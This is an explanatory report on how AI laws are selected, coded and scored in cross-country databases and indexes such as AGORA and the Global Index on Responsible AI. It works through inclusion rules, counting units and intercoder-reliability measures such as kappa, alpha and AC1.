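# Reliability and hidden judgments in coding AI laws for cross-country comparison

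## How does a legal text become a country score?

Databases and indexes of AI policy record what governments have written about artificial intelligence and make the texts comparable across countries. A database holds the texts with labels attached. An index also gives each country a score, usually out of 100, and often a place in a ranking. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile one such ranking for the consultancy Oxford Insights, say that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use it as a benchmark.

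There are many documents to code. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) identified 376 government frameworks on responsible AI across 135 countries. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) counted more than 600 regulatory developments targeting AI providers in about eighteen months. The two totals are not comparable, because one counts frameworks and the other counts developments. Researchers call any such document an "instrument", whether it is a statute, regulation, standard, strategy, guideline or draft.

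Comparing countries means reading their legal texts, or paying someone to, and reducing each one to entries in a spreadsheet. This takes many small decisions, few of which are visible in the final table.

### Trackers, databases and indexes

The products on offer differ in how much judgment their makers have added to the text. A tracker adds the least. It is a list of instruments, typically with a date, a status and a link. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) keeps a well-known one, the Global AI Law and Policy Tracker. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, complain that collections of AI rules tend to leave out their criteria for including a document, and that many seem to get patchy upkeep. (They were launching a competitor at the time.)

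A database adds codes. A code is a label that a reader attaches to a text, such as "requires evaluation" or "binding", and a codebook is the written set of definitions and rules for when each code applies. The main databases are these:

- AGORA, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA* holds laws, regulations and standards from the United States and elsewhere, with a strong American tilt: 140 of the 168 finished records at its launch in July 2024 were US federal texts. It has since passed 1,000 documents, going by a mapping project that CSET describes, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) reached version 1.30.0 on 16 June.
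- Digital Policy Alert, a service that monitors digital regulation worldwide. For their June 2024 comparison, Giardini and Fritz coded 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions against a single list of 74 regulatory requirements.
- The AI Policy Observatory, or OECD.AI, which the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) runs as a continuously updated website on national AI policies.

A composite index rescales, weights and combines many indicators into one number per country. Four come up again and again:

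- The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. It covers 135 countries; the second edition came out in 2026 and rests on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025.
- The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy and research group. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* began in 2021 with 30 countries and 12 metrics. The 2026 edition rates 90 countries and sorts them into five tiers.
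- The Government AI Readiness Index, from Oxford Insights, with 195 countries. The eighth edition, for 2025, exists in two versions, and a careful citation needs the month: Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported China in sixth place in December, and in the January 2026 version that replaced it China is eighth.
- The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published on 19 February to track how countries carry out its own Recommendation on AI. The OECD built it around five areas of national policy.

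Only part of these scores comes from reading laws. In the Global Index, 30% of the weight comes from outside datasets on general conditions, such as device affordability and the share of low-carbon energy. Oxford Insights treats governance as one of six pillars, with AI infrastructure among the others. The OECD combines quantitative and qualitative metrics.

The products also use one another as sources. AGORA's staff search the IAPP tracker for candidates, and the OECD draws on its observatory for its index, so an omission from a source can carry over unnoticed into the product that uses it.

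### One clause, from statute book to ranking

In December 2021 New York City enacted Local Law 144, which governs software that scores or sorts job applicants. AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* has the full text. An employer may not screen people with such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on a public website. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of use counts separately. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Arnold and colleagues use the bias-audit clause, lightly shortened, as their codebook's model example for the code "Bias", so it is one of the easiest cases a coder will meet.

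*Taking Law Seriously* (Plan, 2024) splits the work of turning law into data into conceptualisation (settling on a definition), operationalisation (deciding which elements would show that the definition fits) and coding (looking for those elements in each text). In practice, somebody first has to find the law. AGORA's screeners search official compilations such as Congress.gov, unofficial trackers and researchers' own lists. Where they look is a judgment that affects which laws are included. The team concentrates on English-language documents, so a city ordinance in Wolof or Vietnamese would be much less likely to turn up than one from New York.

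The next step is to decide whether a text is in scope. AGORA includes instruments that "directly and substantively" address AI. Local Law 144 clearly qualifies because its definition of a covered tool names machine learning and artificial intelligence. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 does not qualify, although it applies to racially biased hiring whether or not a machine is involved. A single screener decides and consults colleagues on hard cases.

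Then someone has to decide what counts as one item, known as the unit of analysis. It can be a whole law, a section, a clause or a country. AGORA has one record for Local Law 144 and another, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, for the rule the city later adopted to implement it, which includes instructions for calculating selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. A count of instruments that require bias audits will therefore include both, although an employer faces only one duty. Large statutes pose the opposite problem. The annual US defence authorisation act, for example, is mostly not about AI but has AI provisions scattered through it. AGORA's staff divide such laws into separate instruments along conceptual lines, and someone who divided them differently could get a different count.

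AGORA's annotators read the full instrument and decide whether each of 77 codes applies at any point in the text, so one clause in a 200-page statute earns the same mark as a law that contains nothing else. (The team began tagging some longer texts section by section in 2024, partly for this reason.) For the New York clause, "Bias" is the obvious code. "Evaluation" looks just as obvious, since the first keyword the codebook lists for it is "audit". But its definition covers "requiring, encouraging, etc." the evaluation of AI systems, and the codebook's example is an instruction to the US Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives and metrics for digital readiness. A search on that code would return a hiring audit backed by daily fines, a Pentagon planning duty and any guideline that recommends testing. A second annotator then reviews the whole record and discusses disagreements with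 the first, which is a useful check but a weaker one than having two people code independently.

AGORA's process ends with these labels and produces no score. To contribute to a score, the clause has to be counted in an index, and the Global Index on Responsible AI does not count it. Adams and colleagues accept only frameworks that bind or apply at the national level, so a city law adds nothing to the score of the United States. EU regulations do count, because they bind inside each member state, and the team credited them to all 21 members it assessed. The EU AI Act alone accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceable coverage between the first edition and the second. CAIDP's raters may also consider laws below the national level. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggests that state laws could be supporting the US ranking in that index.

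Suppose Congress passed the New York clause word for word. A researcher assigned to the United States would enter it in a questionnaire, and the index team would turn the answers into numbers. A binding law gets more points than a non-binding one, and broad thematic coverage gets more than partial coverage. Points also depend on features such as public consultation, an implementing body or an exemption for defence. Someone has to judge how much each feature should count, because this isn't specified in any statute.

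The team next rescales every indicator to run from 0 to 100, so that a law on hiring software can be averaged with, say, the gender gap in mobile internet use. To do this, they must judge what should count as the bottom and the top of the scale. They then set the weights. In the Global Index, five themes count equally, and within each theme government policy makes up 60% of the score, general conditions 30% and civil society activity 10%.

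If the clause raised one indicator, "Fairness and Non-Discrimination", from 0 to 100, the theme's policy score would rise by 25 points, because four indicators share that score. Applying the 60 percent and one-fifth weights leaves a gain of 3 points in the country's total. The United States ranks 27th with 53.34 points, so even a national bias-audit regime would move it up just three places, to 24th, between Australia and Japan. This is a generous estimate, because the indicator also depends on evidence of implementation and the United States presumably does not start from zero.

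Ranking involves little judgment compared with the other steps, but it puts countries in order even when their scores are nearly or exactly the same. In the Global Index, Malaysia ranks 54th and the United Arab Emirates 55th, although both score 38.54.

### Reliability and validity

A code's reliability and validity matter at every step from legal text to country score. Reliability, or intercoder reliability, is the degree to which people who independently code the same text assign the same codes. Validity is whether the code measures what it is named for.

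Plan describes a case in which experts coded the same text differently. Helfer and Voeten had coded dissenting opinions at the European Court of Human Rights to see how often dissenters accused the majority of retreating from earlier rights protections. Three other professors re-coded the opinions under stricter rules. On a six-page dissent in *Van der Heijden v. The Netherlands*, one found no such accusation, one answered "No – tossup" and one answered "Yes – tossup". Helfer and Voeten had coded it as a yes. All five specialise in international law. Plan doubts that letting the most experienced coder decide would have settled the disagreement, and it is hard to see how it could have, because the coders disagreed about what the question meant as much as about what the dissent said.

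Local Law 144 has the opposite problem, because coders should agree on it but their coding can be misread. If a hundred coders used AGORA's codebook, all of them should say that "Evaluation" applies, and reliability would be perfect. An analyst might then label that column "places where employers test their hiring software for bias", which the evidence does not support. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, summarises a December 2025 audit in which the New York State Comptroller's team found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies. The city agency had found one. These are possible breaches at a small set of firms, so they do not give a citywide rate, but they are enough to show that the label is wrong. AGORA's code fairly describes the text of the law but does not measure what employers do.

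Adams and colleagues anticipated this and had their researchers look for evidence of implementation as well as for laws. They found it in 55% of the cases where a framework was active. But "implementation" is itself a code with a validity problem, because training courses and workshops count towards it. Seventy countries had evidence of these, but only 28 had an independent oversight body.

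## Which documents count as AI laws?

The rules for which documents to include get less attention than the rules for coding them, but they can change the results more. One widely quoted count listed 20 Russian AI laws in its 2025 edition and five in its 2026 edition. Both figures were running totals of laws passed since 2016, so the number fell because the people counting had changed their inclusion rule, not because of anything Russia did.

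### What AGORA lets in

AGORA includes only instruments that "directly and substantively" address AI. Arnold and colleagues concede that applying this requirement takes judgment, so they give screeners some rules of thumb. To address AI "substantively", an instrument must cover it in the operative text, the part with legal effect. A bill that mentions AI only in its "findings of Congress" (where legislators explain why they are acting) is excluded, as is a regulation that mentions it only in the explanatory notes. A text on machine learning, algorithmic decisions, self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

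The word "directly" excludes more documents. It rules out most laws older than modern machine learning, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, no matter how much they constrain AI in practice. A later regulation or guidance note that applies the Act to racially discriminatory AI would count.

In 2024 the team had one person screening documents and hoped to use two if it ever had the capacity. Its test of agreement between coders used documents that had already passed screening, so it doesn't measure how often two screeners would include the same document.

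AGORA holds far fewer documents than the rule allows. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, staff aim to include every in-scope US federal law and regulation since 2020, enacted or proposed, and every enacted executive order, all within a few months. They collect everything else "ad hoc", including US state law and all documents from other countries. The number of Chinese entries therefore depends heavily on how much time staff have had to collect Chinese documents.

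At launch, US federal texts made up 83% of the finished records. The Emerging Technology Observatory published the latest release in June 2026 without a breakdown by country, so the best current evidence comes from researchers who analysed earlier snapshots:

- Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, drew 684 US federal documents from a collection of just over 1,000, or roughly two-thirds.
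- The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* rests on a snapshot from 23 March 2026. Its makers describe the collection as mostly American and in English, and they warn readers not to treat it as representative of the world.

The federal share has probably fallen since 2024, but the figures aren't quite comparable because the launch figure covers only finished records. Another 278 instruments were waiting for annotation at the time.

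This skew affects anyone who uses the collection to answer questions. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system on 947 AGORA documents and tested it on 300 questions drawn from expert policy commentary. When the relevant document was missing, the system often retrieved a related but outdated one and gave a confident wrong answer. Because governments borrow each other's wording, it also sometimes retrieved a passage from the wrong country and attributed it to the country in the question.

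### Sampling that changes from region to region

AGORA's skew is at least simple to describe. CNTI's *Journalism's New Frontier* is a trickier case. CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, reviewed 188 AI strategies, laws and policies covering more than 99 countries to see how they might affect journalists. The team couldn't read everything, so it sampled, and it sampled differently in different places:

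- In North America, and especially the US, there were too many bills. The team picked documents to show a range of approaches and a spread of states, and did not consider how likely a bill was to pass.
- Elsewhere it compiled a near-complete list from each country's legislative sources and reviewed most of it.
- Where a country had more than 50 national bills, as Mexico did, it preferred comprehensive bills to those that set up committees, amended existing laws or dealt with very specific issues.
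- For EU member states it skipped national laws and strategies altogether, on the grounds that the EU AI Act applies there anyway.

All of these are sensible ways to save time, but they can distort comparisons between regions. CNTI reports that more than half of the documents in every region dealt with privacy and data protection, except in North America, where only eight of 29 did. That gap may reflect how the documents were selected rather than how much lawmakers care about privacy. A selection made for variety will include many narrow bills, on deepfakes for example, that have no reason to mention data protection. A selection that favours comprehensive bills will tend to include more that do. The difference may well be real, since the US has no general federal privacy law, but this sample isn't enough to establish that.

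The sampling rule also affects how much of a collection comes from the US. North America supplies 15% of CNTI's documents, while US federal texts alone supply about two-thirds of AGORA's. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a third collection, with 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions. North America has 95 documents from four jurisdictions, Africa has 13 from 11, and 45 of the 68 jurisdictions have only one each. The paper attributes this pattern to differences in regulatory approach and in which documents are available, not to how active each government is.

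### Counting by keyword

The simplest inclusion rule is to search for a phrase and count the results. The AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, used this method for years. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts 204 laws passed between 2016 and 2024, found by searching legislation from 114 countries for "artificial intelligence".

A phrase search takes little work and is highly reliable, since two people who run it on the same texts should get the same answer. Its validity is much weaker. The examples in the 2025 report include a New York act that makes social media companies publish their terms of service and a $1.26 billion information technology package in Massachusetts, of which AI gets $25 million, or about 2%. A French law made the list because it mentions AI as a tool that the media regulator can use to detect online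 piracy. All three meet the rule, which requires only that the phrase appear.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a new method, with data from Digital Policy Alert. According to the appendix, an automated browser agent searches legislative websites for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm" and similar terms in the local language. Google's Gemini model then classifies each text by relevance and document type, and the pipeline drops texts below a set threshold. Further passes extract the passages that support the classification and details such as the bill number, which helps remove duplicates. Stanford HAI staff then check the included texts by hand. The count now covers only the G20 countries and, as before, only enacted laws.

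| Country | 2025 edition (laws passed 2016–24) | 2026 edition (laws passed 2016–25) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| Portugal | 20 | outside the G20 |
| Belgium | 18 | outside the G20 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

The 2026 column includes an extra year, but the totals fall for five countries. According to a footnote in the 2026 edition, numbers may differ because the method has changed. Russia's total fell by three-quarters, plausibly because the relevance check removed texts that mention AI only in passing. Japan's total more than doubled. New laws are unlikely to explain all of that increase, because the whole G20 passed only 11 in 2025. Wider search terms in Japanese probably explain part of it. Portugal and Belgium, which placed joint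 second and fourth in 2025, no longer appear.

China's count of one law needs particular care because much of Chinese AI regulation consists of measures issued by government departments, which a count of bills passed into law will probably miss, whatever their legal force. American rules made outside Congress appear on separate charts. The 2026 edition has 58 AI-related federal regulations and 150 state laws for 2025. California has passed 62 AI laws since 2016, two and a half times the figure for the United States, so the national figure must include only federal laws. New York City's Local Law 144, which carries daily fines, would appear on none of these charts because a city council passed it.

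Even the rule for counting state laws is described in two different ways. A footnote in the policy chapter limits the count to bills whose final text contains "artificial intelligence". According to the appendix, the team also added laws from a tracker run by the company MultiState, whether or not those laws use the phrase.

### One law or six?

Stanford HAI warns that its totals of AI-related laws may understate policymaking, because a large bill with many AI provisions counts once. Our World in Data republishes the series in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), where it repeats this warning next to the chart and adds that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

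AGORA's staff instead divide a large mixed act, such as the annual US defence authorisation act, into separate entries. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *ETO AGORA* website has a separate collection of AI provisions for each of the six defence authorisation acts from fiscal years 2021 to 2026, but only one collection for all Chinese law and policy.

Some of the resulting entries are tiny. One is Section 14 of a US act on flood forecasting, which concerns a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible research priority. In Hung and colleagues' tally, this section counts the same as a major executive order, and they list the equal weighting among their limitations.

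A toy example shows how much a comparison depends on the unit counted. Suppose the world has only three AI instruments: an EU regulation with 100 articles and a Chinese measure with 24, both entirely about AI, and a huge US defence act with six sections on AI.

| Counting rule | EU | China | US | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each instrument counts once | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| Split mixed acts, keep AI-only texts whole | 1 | 1 | 6 | US first, EU and China tied |
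| Every AI section or article counts | 100 | 24 | 6 | EU, China, US |
| Once per country where the law applies | 27 | 1 | 1 | EU first, China and US tied |

Every row is based on the same texts, but the US ranks first under one rule and last under another. The EU leads by a factor of 27 when laws are counted by where they apply.

AGORA's practice is closest to the row that splits mixed acts. A law devoted entirely to AI gets one entry, while the defence act, which is mostly about other things, gets six. If Congress passed the same six sections as a single AI act, the American count would fall from six to one. Counting every article would give higher counts to countries that write their laws in short articles.

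Published comparisons differ in how they count the EU AI Act. The Global Index on Responsible AI credits it to each of the 21 member states it assessed. CNTI treats it as one regional law, in place of the member states' own laws. Stanford's 2026 chart of laws by country has no bar for the EU.

Counts of AI laws also depend on whether they include unenacted bills. In 2024, members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills and passed four, according to Stanford HAI, so a collection that includes proposals, as AGORA does for US federal law, will grow much faster than one that includes only enacted laws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort AGORA's documents into "hard law", which creates enforceable duties, and softer kinds such as guidelines. The model classified most of them as hard law, but only 43% of the hard-law documents were enacted and 46% were defunct, presumably in large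 part because the bills died when a Congress ended. The label describes what a text would do if it were enacted, so counting every hard-law document as a binding rule would overstate the number in force by a factor of more than two.

### Should older general law count?

General law, including securities regulation, civil rights law, negligence law, contract law and the criminal code, applies to AI systems in some circumstances. Arnold and colleagues call this body of law "potentially unbounded" and point out that people can dispute whether any particular piece of it applies. A screener who had to rule on every such law would never finish, and a second screener would produce a different list. Excluding general law gives the team a boundary that people can apply fairly consistently.

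A collection limited to laws that explicitly address AI loses nothing as a record of what legislators have written about AI, but it can mislead badly as a measure of how heavily a country regulates AI. In March 2024, France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in a case that involved training its chatbot Bard on French news content without notifying publishers. Stanford HAI's 2025 report includes the fine among the year's major policy events and describes the offence as a breach of EU intellectual property rules. Those rules would probably fail AGORA's test, and a search for "artificial intelligence" would probably miss them too. Someone who read only the report's list of AI laws would find a French law that lets a regulator use AI against piracy, but not the rules under which Google was fined.

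Counting only documents about AI can also make whole sectors look less regulated than they are. Hung and colleagues compared how often AGORA's federal documents mention each of 14 sectors with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable those sectors are to AI risks. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable on 17 of 24 risks, yet in every broad area of risk the researchers examined, fewer than 30% of the documents mentioned finance. Health care had a similar gap. Congress and the agencies may have neglected these sectors, or the sectors may already have extensive rules and need fewer new laws specific to AI. The researchers acknowledge that AGORA's data can't show which explanation is right, but they think the gap deserves a closer look because older rules may not deal with problems such as opaque automated decisions.

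Whole regions can look empty for this reason too. CNTI found no reference to freedom of expression in any AI document from Sub-Saharan Africa or from the Middle East and North Africa. It notes that many countries already guarantee that freedom in their constitutions, which override AI policies. (Whether governments honour the guarantee is another matter, as CNTI also notes.)

AGORA's exception for guidance that applies old law to AI helps, but it favours governments that publish a lot. A country gains an entry if its regulator issues a note explaining that a decades-old equality act covers hiring software, but not if the regulator instead takes an employer to court under that act, although other employers will probably pay more attention to the lawsuit. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that AGORA also misses places that govern AI through informal norms, because it holds only written instruments.

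A comparison can account for existing law without listing every older statute. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of AI regulation whose dimensions include enforcement, sectoral coverage and the "maturity of the digital legal landscape". For the maturity dimension, a coder makes one judgment about each jurisdiction's background law. However, the paper applies the taxonomy to only five jurisdictions, and maturity is such a broad concept that two experts could easily disagree about it.

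Another option is to fix the questions rather than the set of documents. Researchers would ask, for example, whether an employer in each country may lawfully use a biased hiring tool, and accept any relevant law as the answer, whether or not it mentions AI. The fixed list of questions limits the work, and countries that rely on older law no longer appear unregulated. But answering the questions takes someone who knows each country's general law, which costs far more than a screener running keyword searches. Until that work is funded, readers should take a blank row in a database to mean "no AI-specific instrument found", which is a much weaker claim than "unregulated".

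## How often do human coders agree?

Two people who code the same documents separately will disagree about some of the codes. Few AI policy projects report how often this happens, and the published figures are hard to interpret because the same set of answers can produce an agreement score of 0.29 or 0.91, depending on the formula.

### Five ways to measure agreement

Suppose two coders read 100 documents and answer one yes/no question about each, such as whether it requires bias audits. Both say yes to 2 documents and both say no to 90. Only the first coder says yes to another 4, and only the second says yes to the remaining 4, so each coder says yes 6 times.

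Percent agreement, or raw agreement, is the share of documents on which the coders gave the same answer. Here it is (2 + 90) / 100 = 0.92. It is easy to understand but includes matches that coders would reach by luck. For example, two people who answered no for nearly all the documents without reading them would also agree most of the time.

Chance-corrected measures try to remove the luck. The usual formula is:

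(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance. The main measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

- Cohen's kappa uses each coder's own rate of saying yes, which is 6% for both. Two guessers with that rate would both say yes 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the time and both say no 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.8872, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.
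- Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). The coders disagreed on 0.08 of the documents. To get the expected figure, pool all 200 answers (12 yes, 188 no) and work out how often two answers drawn at random would differ: 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199) = 0.113. Alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.113, or about 0.29. It also works with more than two coders, missing answers and rating scales.
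- Guilford's G sets chance agreement at one half, as if the coders were flipping coins. The formula then shrinks to 2 × agreement − 1, which gives 0.84.
- Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. Here that is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91.

### Why rare codes pull the figures apart

The measures differ because the code is rare. If the two coders still disagreed on 8 documents, 4 in each direction, but the other 92 were 46 shared yeses and 46 shared noes, the differences would disappear.

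| Measure | Rare code (2 shared yeses, 90 shared noes) | Common code (46 and 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Guilford's G | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The coders disagreed the same number of times in both columns. Kappa and alpha are low for the rare code because coders who were guessing would agree on 89% of documents. That leaves only 11 percentage points for agreement above chance, and eight disagreements remove most of them. AC1 is high for the same code because its formula assumes that coders guess only some of the time, and less often when the answers are more lopsided, so it subtracts very little for chance agreement.

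Critics of kappa object that the mix of documents can lower it regardless of how well the coders do, and the table gives this objection some support. But the low kappa also reflects a disagreement that AC1 obscures. Of the 10 documents that at least one coder marked yes, both coders marked only 2 yes. A lawyer who asked the first coder for a list of laws that require bias audits would get six, four of which the second coder would reject.

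How much these disagreements matter depends on how the data are used. Both coders would report that 6% of the documents require bias audits, so a researcher who needs only the percentage could use either coder's data. Random errors can cancel out in a total, but not in a list of which documents require audits, or in a country's score when it depends on one or two documents, as it often does in an index.

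Rare codes are normal in AI policy databases, because many codes in a codebook of dozens will apply to only a few documents. If nobody applies a code, raw agreement, G and AC1 are all perfect, while kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero). Projects should therefore publish raw agreement, at least one chance-corrected figure and the number of times each coder used the code, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

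### AGORA's test

AGORA is one of the few AI policy collections with a published reliability test. Arnold and colleagues assigned each of 21 instruments to two pairs of people with no members in common. Each pair followed the normal routine, in which an annotator applies the codes and a validator reviews them. This produced two sets of answers on all 77 codes for each instrument, or 1,617 comparisons in total. The design is good because it tests the finished records that users see, not just the annotators' first drafts.

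The team reports a "Guilford's g" of 91.4, ranging from 71.4 to 1 across codes, and a Gwet's AC1 of .83, ranging from .43 to 1. It describes this agreement as "variable but generally substantial".

Those two labels can't both be right. For a yes/no code and two coders (or two pairs), AC1 can never be lower than G, but in AGORA's results the supposed AC1 is lower than the supposed G, both overall and for the worst code. G always deducts one half for chance, while AC1 deducts 2q(1 − q), which is one half when yes and no are equally common and smaller otherwise, and a smaller deduction gives a higher score.

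The figures do fit if "g" is really raw agreement and "AC1" is really G. Twice 0.914 minus 1 is 0.828, which rounds to the published .83. Likewise, 71.4% is 15 of the 21 instruments, and twice that fraction minus 1 rounds to the published .43. Swapping the two labels doesn't work, because a G of .43 means that the pairs split on six of the 21 instruments. With six splits, AC1 can't be higher than about 0.62, so the lowest AC1 could not be 71.4%.

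All of this is an inference from the published numbers, but it's hard to see what else would produce both matches. A correction or a newer test could settle it. The Emerging Technology Observatory acknowledges in AGORA's documentation that annotators' judgment could make tagging inconsistent, but the passages on that risk and on validation give no agreement figure.

If the labels are wrong, AGORA's true AC1 would be roughly 0.89, higher than the published value. More importantly, the error would mean that the headline figure of 91.4 is not corrected for chance, which accounts for much of the agreement in this database.

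AGORA's annotators applied an average of 10.2 of the 77 codes to each instrument, or about 13%. Two people who ticked codes at random at that rate would both tick a given code 1.8% of the time and both leave it blank 75.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 77% of decisions. A blank form would match a real annotator's form on about 87%.

If the 21 test instruments had the usual number of codes, it's possible to go a little further:

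- The two pairs disagreed on between six and seven codes per instrument, where random tickers would have disagreed on almost 18. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63 across all codes taken together.
- Each pair applied about ten codes, and about seven of those were the same. So when a user filters AGORA by a code, roughly one result in three might not have been there if a different pair had done the work.

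The real kappa is probably a bit lower than 0.63, because some codes are much more common than others. Coders who guessed using each code's own frequency would agree more than 77% of the time.

These averages are a poor guide to the reliability of any single code. A typical code would apply to only about three of the 21 instruments. If two pairs agree on 19 of 21, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%. The article gives only the range across codes, so a reader can't tell which code had six disagreements or whether the codes with perfect scores were ever applied. Anyone who builds an analysis on one AGORA code should recode a sample of documents.

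The test is also partly out of date because, according to the documentation, annotators now usually apply codes segment by segment. Each code is rarer when the unit is a paragraph or a section, so the 2024 figures may not carry over. The public dataset also includes records still waiting for a validator, though users can filter them out.

### Do lawyers agree more?

AGORA's annotators included undergraduate and graduate students, so more legal training might have helped. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024) examine this question in detail for EU law in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*. They trained eight third-year law students for three months, over more than ten rounds, and revised the guidelines until the remaining disagreements no longer seemed to come from different readings of the instructions. Two or three students then independently annotated each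 of 200 provisions, drawn at random from EU regulations with no more than one from each regulation.

The students did very well on concrete things, with a kappa of .91 for references to other laws and .85 for quantities. They did much worse on a provision's legal effect, which is closer to what AI policy databases try to record. In the table below, a "permission" is a freedom that somebody can take back, a "right" is an inherent entitlement, and a "power" is the ability to impose duties, permissions or prohibitions on others.

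| Code | Raw agreement, first attempt | Alpha, first attempt | Alpha after students rechecked | Alpha after an arbiter's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | .85 | .69 | .73 | .89 |
| Permission | .90 | .71 | .76 | .91 |
| Prohibition | .95 | .49 | .71 | .98 |
| Right | .94 | .50 | .46 | .59 |
| Power | .89 | .25 | .35 | .64 |

These results show the rare-code effect. Obligations have the lowest raw agreement of the five codes but one of the highest alphas, because they are very common in EU regulations. Prohibitions are much rarer, and each student found only 8 to 14 of them at the first attempt.

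This doesn't mean the low alphas are just an artefact. Working back from the raw agreement and the alpha for "power" gives an AC1 of about 0.87, which most readers would consider excellent. Yet the students struggled with that code, and van Dijck and colleagues conclude that its guidelines need more work. AC1 assumes that lopsided codes are mostly easy to apply, but "power" was both rare and hard.

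A common rule of thumb, which the study cites, treats an alpha of .80 as reliable and .67 as good enough for tentative conclusions. On the first attempt, none of the five codes reached .80 and only two passed .67. Scores this low aren't unusual for legal texts. The study also cites a 2023 review by Braun of 29 publications that used annotated legal data, in which the average alpha was .677 and the average Cohen's kappa was .76.

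Agreement is no better when experts apply the EU AI Act itself. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) asked six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers to judge 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as credit-scoring and exam-monitoring tools. Three of the six read each excerpt and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that the system complied with one article of the Act. Their ratings had an alpha of 0.651.

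This task differs from coding a statute, because the experts had to apply the law to a set of facts and not just say what the law contains. The rare-code problem can't explain the result, though, since the experts used the whole scale (56 ones and 111 fives among 360 ratings). A language model wrote the excerpts, and the team steered two-thirds of them towards a violation. Real company documents may be less clear-cut, which would lower agreement in practice.

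Much of the disagreement came from two experts. On average, one rated systems 0.917 points below the others and one rated them 0.600 points above. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in to avoid choosing their data after seeing the results. This was the right decision, because there is no evidence that the strict expert was wrong. The Act is new, courts have not interpreted it, and the technical standards that will spell out its requirements aren't finished. In the most extreme case, three experts judged a credit-scoring system against the article on risk management and gave it 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark records only the median rating, 5, so its answer key doesn't show the dissent.

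### Mistakes, vague definitions and ambiguous law

An agreement figure counts disagreements but gives no hint of their cause, and the cause determines what a team should do next.

Sometimes a coder simply makes a mistake, such as missing a clause on page 140. More training, shorter documents or a second reader will help. The EU study gives a rough idea of how common such mistakes are. After the first attempt, van Dijck and colleagues told the students which passages they disagreed on, but not what the others had marked, and the students reconsidered alone. Alpha for prohibitions rose from .49 to .71, so many of the original disagreements were probably mistakes that the students recognised when they looked again. Alpha for powers rose only from .25 to .35, and for rights it fell slightly.

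Vague definitions cause a different kind of disagreement. The guidelines told students to mark references to documents "that can be considered 'law'". One student included technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 15415, and another left them out, though neither was careless. A sentence in the codebook saying whether technical standards count would fix this, and anyone who compares AI standards across countries will need one too.

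Splitting documents into pieces causes a related problem. The students saw one provision at a time, so when a provision let old stock stay on sale until it ran out, they could not check whether it was an exception to a general rule. Some marked it as an exception and others did not. AGORA's segment tags have the same limitation by design. According to the documentation, the tags treat each segment as standing alone, without its cross-references or the definitions of its terms. This rule probably makes annotators more consistent, since they all ignore the same things, but it can also make the codes less valid. For example, a clause that bans "covered systems" may seem unrelated to facial recognition to someone who has not read the definition of a covered system.

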